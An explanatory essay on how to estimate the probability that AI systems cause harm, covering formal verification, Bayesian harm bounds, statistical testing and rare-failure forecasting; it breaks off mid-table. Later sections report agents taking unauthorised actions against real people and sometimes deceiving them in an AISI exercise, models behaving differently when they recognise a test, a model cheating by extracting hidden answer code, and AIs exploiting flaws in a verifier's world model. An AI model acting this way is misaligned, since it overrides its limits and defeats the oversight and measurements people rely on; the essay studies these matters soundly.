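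A shop might use two AI systems, one that orders more stock whenever sales are brisk and another that cuts prices whenever the storeroom is full. Each does exactly what its designer intended, and no test or inspection of either one alone would reveal a fault. Together they could ruin the shop, because lower prices increase sales, which trigger larger orders, which fill the storeroom and trigger another price cut. Requiring the manager to approve large orders could remove the fault without changing either system.

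The agent that tidied customer databases was likewise far safer in some deployments than in others, so a developer who has measured a model's safety in her own product hasn't measured its safety in the products that other companies build with the model.

The model's own properties still matter, however. In the example with conditions A and B, suppose that engineers improve the AI so that it is safe with probability 0.99, instead of 0.9, when someone tries to misuse it. The overall probability now lies between 0.9945 and 0.999, even though we know no more about *b*. If they could make the AI equally safe under both conditions, *b* would not matter. The less an AI's safety varies between conditions, the less anyone needs to know about which of them it will meet. Work on the model itself, including proofs about it, is therefore useful even if safety is ultimately a property of the whole system,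 but it helps only with conditions that the engineers have thought to examine.

Later researchers have tried to bring the environment into the proof. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research agency ARIA, observed that nobody yet has a technical solution that ensures powerful AI systems interact as intended with "real-world systems and populations". He suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might provide one. Goertzel and Pitt had said that a proof of physical friendliness would need a model of the world, and they doubted anyone could supply it. In August 2026 ARIA moved this line of work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

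## Calculating risk from a model

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, some of the physicists working on it worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If it made nitrogen nuclei fuse, this would release more heat, which might make more nuclei fuse until the reaction spread through the atmosphere. The physicists calculated whether this could happen, and some people now want AI developers to follow their example.

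### Igniting the atmosphere

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the best-known version of the calculation at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the test. It probably resembles the reasoning that physicists had relied on before the test. The three men compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. Electrons in a very hot gas radiate, and the air is transparent enough to let the radiation escape. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses, so they calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and looked for an ignition temperature, at which production would catch up with loss.

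Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction whenever two nuclei came into contact. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio fell to low single figures at about 100 billion degrees, but they thought a bomb could hardly heat the air that much. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wanted further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

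In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, ruled out ignition of the air and the oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

If the calculated losses are three times the gains, the air can ignite only if the physicists have misjudged the ratio by at least a factor of three. To get a probability of ignition, someone has to estimate how likely a mistake that large is.

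The probability of ignition people quote comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, who discussed it with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Most retellings put it at three in a million. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report copied by News Sniffer, puts it at "slightly less" than one in three million, about nine times lower. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave neither figure, and nobody seems to have published a derivation of either. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already considered ignition impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. Compton's figure was probably a judgement about how far to trust the physics.

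The physicists could leave human behaviour out of the calculation because nitrogen nuclei react the same way whoever sets off the bomb and whatever anyone has predicted about it. Once the designers had fixed the bomb's size, the result depended on quantities that physicists could measure in a laboratory or that had a physical maximum. In terms of Goertzel's equations, the physicists knew enough about *r*, the rule for how the environment changes. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, not in physics.

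### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to make a similar calculation. He and three of his students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he thought it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about their systems, and he wanted several of them to agree on a method so that the results would create political pressure. His own estimate of about 90% came from games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one, and assumes that the results apply to controlling a real superintelligence.

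This quantity varies with the deployment conditions and with the precautions people take in response to an estimate, so "constant" is a misleading name for it. Two companies could therefore apply the same method correctly to similar systems and get different answers. A shared method would still be useful, because companies that disagreed could see which of their assumptions differed.

The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate the strength of both the process they feared and radiation, a well-understood process that worked against it. The larger difficulty with AI is that nobody has a comparable theory of how strongly human oversight would hold back an AI more capable than its overseers. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that there was still no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

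### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops Dalrymple's idea of combining models of the world with proofs into a family of methods called "guaranteed safe AI". Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound that others can audit.

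Suppose an AI controls the pump for a town's water tank. The tank holds 500 cubic metres, and the fire brigade needs at least 100 in reserve. Every hour the AI chooses how much to pump in, from 0 to 80 cubic metres.

1. The world model is that the level after an hour equals the present level, plus the water pumped in, minus the water used. The town uses between 20 and 60 cubic metres an hour.
2. The specification is that the level stays between 100 and 500.
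3. The verifier tests each proposal against both extremes of use. If the tank holds 130 and the AI proposes to pump 20, heavy use could bring the level down to 90, so the verifier rejects the proposal. It would accept 30 or more.

The AI always has an acceptable choice. At a level of 100 it can pump anything from 60 to 80, and at a level of 500 anything from 0 to 20. By induction, a tank that starts within the limits stays within them as long as the world model is accurate. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only its proposals.

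The guarantee fails if a digger breaks a water main and water use jumps to 300 cubic metres an hour. To allow for such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI with a proof covering *n* steps stays within its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose water use leaves the assumed range in at most one hour in 100,000. A year has 8,760 hourly steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe year is about 92%. To raise it to 99.9%, the water company would have to know that such an hour comes at most about once in a thousand years, and no water company has records that long.

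The guarantee can also take other forms. A verifier might prove that the AI meets the specification for every input, or only that the probability of a violation is below some limit. It might also estimate such a limit, with the estimate becoming exact as computing power grows. In each case, the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and exaggerate those effects where possible, as the Los Alamos physicists did.

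Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone managed to build them. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top, the AI needs no world model, because it meets its specification in every possible world. They also rank specifications, from human judges who rely on intuition to a complete formal statement of everything people might want.

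They support the approach with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% a decade. The example shows how much a good theory can achieve, but engineers had thousands of bridges and many collapses to learn from, and a bridge does not behave differently under inspection, as an AI might.

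### A bound that allows for rival theories

Often nobody knows which world model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask whether an AI can still limit the risk of an action when several theories of the world fit its data. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If it adopts the most pessimistic estimate, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that estimate, but one member with an absurd theory could block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its plausibility.

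Let *D* be the data so far, *x* a proposed action and its circumstances, *H* the event that harm follows, and τ any theory on the AI's list. P(τ | D) is the plausibility of the theory given the data, which comes from Bayes' rule: the theory's starting weight, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, then rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. P(H | x, τ) is the probability of harm if τ is true. The AI looks for the "cautious" theory, τᶜ, for which the product P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ) is largest. If τ* is the true theory, the bound is:

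P(H | x, τ*) ≤ P(H | x, τᶜ)

In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the cautious theory. This holds once there are enough data, provided that the observations are independent samples from the same source and that the true theory is on the list with a starting weight above zero. Under those conditions the true theory eventually becomes more plausible than any other. From then on:

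P(τ* | D) × P(H | x, τ*) ≤ P(τᶜ | D) × P(H | x, τᶜ) ≤ P(τ* | D) × P(H | x, τᶜ)

The first step holds because τᶜ has the largest product, and the second because τ* has the largest plausibility. Dividing the first and last expressions by P(τ* | D) gives the bound.

Here is an example with three theories and invented numbers.

| Theory | Plausibility after the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
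| Mild | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 5% | 0.245% |
| Severe | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |

The average probability of harm, the sum of the last column, is 0.4%. The cautious theory is the moderate one, so the bound is 5%. If the AI may act only when the risk is below 1%, it would act if it used the average but refuse if it used the bound. If the mild theory is true, using the bound would make it refuse an action with a risk of only 0.1%.

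If the severe theory is true and the data have been misleading so far, the risk is 60% and the bound is wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that some amount of data is enough to prevent this, but in general the AI can't tell whether it has reached that amount.

An AI's observations are also rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. For this case Bengio and colleagues derive bounds that hold only with some probability, and a bound that holds with higher probability is generally looser. One such bound follows from a general fact about Bayesian updating. If τ* is true, there is at most a probability δ that its plausibility ever falls below δ times its starting weight, P(τ*). So, with probability at least 1 − δ:

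P(H | x, τ*) ≤ P(τᶜ | D) × P(H | x, τᶜ) ÷ (δ × P(τ*))

If the three theories in the table began with equal weights and δ is 5%, the bound is about 15%. If the true theory were instead one of a hundred with equal starting weights, and the largest product were the same, the formula would give 4.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. An AI that considers more theories is more likely to include the true one, but it has to give each a smaller starting weight, which loosens the bound.

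If the true theory is missing from the list, neither bound applies. With enough independent data, the AI will then favour the listed theories that come closest to the truth, but those may still badly understate the risk of a particular action. Bengio and colleagues therefore do derive a probability of harm, but the derivation depends on judgement, mainly in choosing the theories and their starting weights.

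### Modelling people and defining harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, shares Goertzel and Pitt's doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for strong guarantees. He adds that even with complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data on the starting conditions to prove much about an AI in the real world. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, software testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

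People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the world model can list the things a person might do, rather than predict which they will do, and the verifier can check that the AI meets its specification for every one of those actions. The water tank example works this way, since the check doesn't depend on how likely the town is to use 20 cubic metres or 60.

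This is a good solution when the set is small. But if the town might use anything up to 300 cubic metres an hour, the verifier would reject every pumping rate whenever the tank held less than 320 cubic metres, and the company would need a bigger pump or a bigger tank. A chatbot's users might do almost anything with its advice. If the set includes all those possible actions, the verifier will reject almost every useful answer, and if someone removes the unlikely ones, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement of what is unlikely.

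Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be acting in a world that a model can predict. If so, an AI dangerous enough to need a guarantee would be evidence that an adequate world model is possible. But an AI could succeed with an accurate model of a single route to its goal, while a verifier needs a model good enough to rule out harm by every route. Their more persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them.

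Defining harm can be as hard as modeling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead be that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone has to find out what it believes. Bengio and colleagues account for the ambiguity in the probabilities by having an AI that is unsure how to interpret "harm" treat the interpretations as rival theories. They leave open how to produce the data from which it would learn about harm.

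Even a precise specification can omit something people want. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a team that used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used file compression program, in a language that supports proofs. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it, so anyone who wants smaller files has to specify that separately.

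Specifications are easier to write in narrow domains. Engineers routinely write them for robots that must avoid collisions and for controllers that must keep a machine within a safe range. Hatfield-Dodds, who is sceptical of the wider programme, broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of general-purpose AI.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

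ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to apply these ideas. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do economically useful work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an output only after verifying it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop such guarantees for particular applications.

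In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

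ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper does not protect against people who can run an equally powerful AI without one.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with industrial partners on AI tools. In 2026 ARIA gave £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA doesn't report that any AI system in use has a proven limit on its probability of causing harm.

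The cybersecurity projects have a reasonable chance of producing guarantees, because software is far easier to model than society. The main obstacle has been the labor required. Ammann notes that experts spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. AI may reduce that labor considerably. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A proof that a firewall works would rule out some ways for an AI or a criminal to cause harm, but it wouldn't give the probability that the AI is safe.

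### When the argument itself is wrong

Every probability in this section depends on an argument that could contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or the arithmetic might be wrong.

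Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. If the disaster happens, it happens either with *A* true or with *A* false, and never both. So P(X) is the probability of *X* and *A* together, plus the probability of *X* and not-*A* together. The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, which gives:

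P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a developer proves that the risk from an AI is at most one in a million if her model is right. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong, and a 5% chance of harm if it is. The case where the model is right adds at most 0.98 × 0.000001, or 0.00000098, to the total risk. The case where it is wrong adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The total is about one in a thousand, and 99.9% of it comes from the second case, where the 2% and the 5% are both judgements.

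| Bound if the model is right | Chance the model is wrong | Chance of harm if it is wrong | Overall risk, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 50% | 1 in 100 |

Making the proof a million times stronger, as in the second row, has almost no effect on the risk. The developer would reduce it more by having other people check the model, or by finding a second argument that doesn't share its premises. If two independent arguments each had a 2% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 0.04% of the time. With a 5% chance of harm when both are wrong, the risk would fall to about one in 50,000.

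She could avoid guessing the 5% by assuming that harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, as the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ in effect does. Her bound would then be about 2%, twenty times higher, and it would still depend on her judgement that the model has a 2% chance of being wrong.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case, because some people feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. If there were a one in a million chance that the argument for the collider's safety was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be one in a trillion. That is still very small, but it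 is 10²⁸ times higher than Mangano's figure. A collider can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the probability of a flaw should never be used as the probability of disaster.

The formula also shows how much confidence Compton's number would have required. Suppose there was a 5% chance of ignition if the physicists' argument was wrong. To keep the total risk below three in a million, the chance that the argument was wrong had to be below about six in 100,000. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had exaggerated the dangers at each step, which is a good reason for confidence. But they also wanted better experiments, so it is hard to see how anyone could have derived a figure that small.

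For an AI, the chance of harm if the model is wrong may be much higher than 5%. Errors in a physicist's model do not affect how nitrogen behaves, but an AI that has to get its plans past a verifier may find errors in the verifier's model and use them, even without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a plan picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful but passing because of an error in the world model. An AI that compares a million plans will come across about a hundred such plans, and if the error also makes them look unusually effective, it will choose one of them.

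## Measuring failure rates by testing

A developer who has no trustworthy model for calculating an AI's failure rate can run the AI many times and count its failures. Counting requires no theory of why the AI behaves as it does, and others can check the resulting frequency. But the count supports a claim about real use only if the trials resemble real use and someone notices every failure. Even then, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the developer can establish.

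### The rule of three

Suppose an AI completes *n* trials without failing. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high value of *p* would make the record very unlikely, so statisticians look for the value at which its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 100 trials the rule gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%.

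The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. This is different from being 95% confident that the rate is below the bound, because a person's confidence also depends on what she knew before the test.

The developer of the agent that tidies customer databases needs 300,000 tasks without a bad deletion to show that it wrongly deletes records at most once in 100,000 tasks. An agent that only just meets this standard would average three bad deletions in a test of that length, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, an agent would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the standard. If the developer allows one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and she needs roughly 474,000 tasks.

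The rule also works for hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. They could run 10,000 copies at once and finish in 34 years, but the test would cover only the conditions that occurred during those 34 years.

Some safety-critical systems have had requirements like the billion-hour target. These led Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They concluded in the 1993 paper that testing alone can't demonstrate such reliability. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two possible ways round it.

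Engineers hoped two methods would reduce the testing needed to show that a program rarely fails. The first uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need far too much testing. The second has separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a failure in one does no harm unless the others fail too. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both fail together in one hour out of ten billion. But if one in every 1,000 failures comes from a mistake that both teams made, joint failures happen about once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often. Ruling out such shared mistakes by experiment would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

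### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may have inspected the code or proved some of its properties. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results.

Someone with no such knowledge might treat every failure rate as equally plausible. If she does, then after *T* hours without a failure, she should put the probability of no failure in the next *t* hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 without one is only 50%.

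Conservative Bayesian inference is for people who know more than this but can't justify a complete set of starting probabilities. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs and give the most pessimistic answer. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), these worst-case probabilities are consistent with the assessor's beliefs but may not be the ones she holds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses evidence that includes some confidence that a system has no faults.

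Suppose that an engineer is 90% confident that her program is free of faults, and has no idea how often it would fail if it did have one. Let λ be its failure rate in that case. After *T* clean hours, the probability that the next *t* hours are also clean is:

(0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λ(T + t))) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λT))

A program with a very high λ would probably have failed in the test, and one with a very low λ would probably not fail in the next *t* hours either, so the worst case lies between them. When *t* equals *T*, the worst case is a rate of about 0.72 failures per *T* hours, for which the formula gives 97.4%. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, she can put the chance of another 1,000 at 97.4% or more, far better than even odds. For the next 10,000 hours, she can put it at 92.7% or more.

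The method helps much less with the billion-hour target. In the worst case, a faulty program fails only slightly more often than the target allows, so it is hard to distinguish from a fault-free one by testing. The engineer starts out 90% confident that her program meets the target, and 10,000 hours without a failure raise that to only 90.00009%. Nearly all of her confidence still comes from whatever made her 90% sure before the test. Reaching 95% would take about 750 million hours without a failure.

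That starting confidence might be reasonable for a short program that several people have checked. It isn't reasonable for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because we already know that these models sometimes fail. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood judged that, in general, the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

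### Forecasting failures too rare to see

People send language models billions of queries a day, so very rare failures matter. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chatbot for which one prompt in 100 million is a request it should refuse but would probably comply with. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

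Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures of this kind from tests in which none occur. A language model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the proportion of attempts that succeed the query's "elicitation probability". It shows how close a query comes to causing a failure even if nobody has yet seen it cause one. Their method has five steps:

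1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries people will send in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
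5. Extend the line to a share of one in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The result is a forecast for the most dangerous of the *n* queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line, though not for every distribution.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. So the developer should expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries to work about once in 60 attempts, although none of her test queries worked more than once in 10,000.

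Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI write 100,000 queries about each substance and tested four models from the company Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their straight-line forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts made by fitting a bell curve to all the scores were wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time.

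They also report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and truth was less than 0.02. The method did better at forecasting what share of queries would pass a given danger level, with an average error of about a factor of six. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model's answers may not match its actions.

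These experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the test queries always came from the same source as the rest. The second condition matters, Schwarzer and Niekum explain, because if the most dangerous kind of query is common enough to turn up in use but too rare to turn up in the test, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low. They tried the method on toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

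Their remedy is to fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game in which a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze-like game with rare traps. Goertzel had suggested in 2010 that an AI should aim to make its own results easy to estimate, and this is a small working example. Like other estimates from tests, the forecast covers only the kind of risk that the developer has chosen to score.

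### Making failures more common on purpose

Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common during the test, then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes doing this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces many harmful answers. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure.

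This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that failure rate, ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no failures in 500 answers. But each estimate is for a single query, so a developer still has to know which queries people will send. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

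Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a random input will make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. They used models so small that they could find the true probabilities by running each kind of input 4.3 billion times. They tested outputs with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion.

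Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models. They found that the earlier methods that search for inputs often find none that trigger the rarest outputs, so they estimate the probability as zero. Another earlier method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if an event requires passing six levels, and one in ten of the cases that reach each level pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each step only requires finding cases that occur one time in ten.

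Their method did better overall when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The older method that overestimates did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. So even with the true answers available, nobody can say which estimate is best without first deciding how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, came across a more serious kind of failure while running AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and sometimes tried to deceive them. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

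Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. To allow for chance, we can ask which true rates are reasonably compatible with that result. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent and alike, the observed share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122), and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. The observed 8.2% meets this condition for every *p* from about 4.5% to 14.4%. (Statisticians call this the Wilson score interval, after Edwin Wilson.)

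The runs were not alike, though. AISI tested seven models, and nine of the ten runs involved one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

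The overall figure depends mostly on how many of the runs AISI gave to Mythos 5. It would have been about 21% if AISI had tested only that model, and about 1% if AISI had left it out.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and materials with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to a single sustained line of activity. If, because of such links, the 122 runs contain only as much information as about 30 independent runs, the interval for all seven models widens to between 2.6% and 23%.

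Even a correct interval would apply only to these tasks and settings. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the exercise's intended scope to solve it. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The public uses these models under different conditions, where the rate could be far lower, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The argument from inputs therefore applies to this measured frequency. The test did establish that the behaviour is possible, because a single case is enough to show that.

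### Tests that resemble real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests match real use more closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

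Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. For the model GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues made their worst error on a kind of cheating, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the true figure was 35.2. They blame differences between the simulated and real surroundings, such as the tools the model could use. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the real surroundings perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

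For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by at least half, however, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases. This is an advantage because a developer most needs a forecast when something has changed.

This work is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast some failure rates before release and then check them. But it concerns fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about three in 100,000 conversations, which is the upper limit the rule of three gives after about 100,000 conversations without a case. The main forecasts also did not cover business customers or OpenAI's coding tool.

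### Recognising a test and scoring it

A test that looks like real use to the developer may not look that way to the AI. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it thinks the task is real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the tests will show a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running a million more tests would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate near 0.1%.

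Real conversations help with this because they contain fewer signs of a test. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since an agent may do something harmful because it thinks the situation is fictional. AISI has mixed evidence about whether its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

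Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can affect the result more than chance does. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. People often use such measures in safety arguments to claim that a model isn't yet capable enough to cause a certain harm.

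GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
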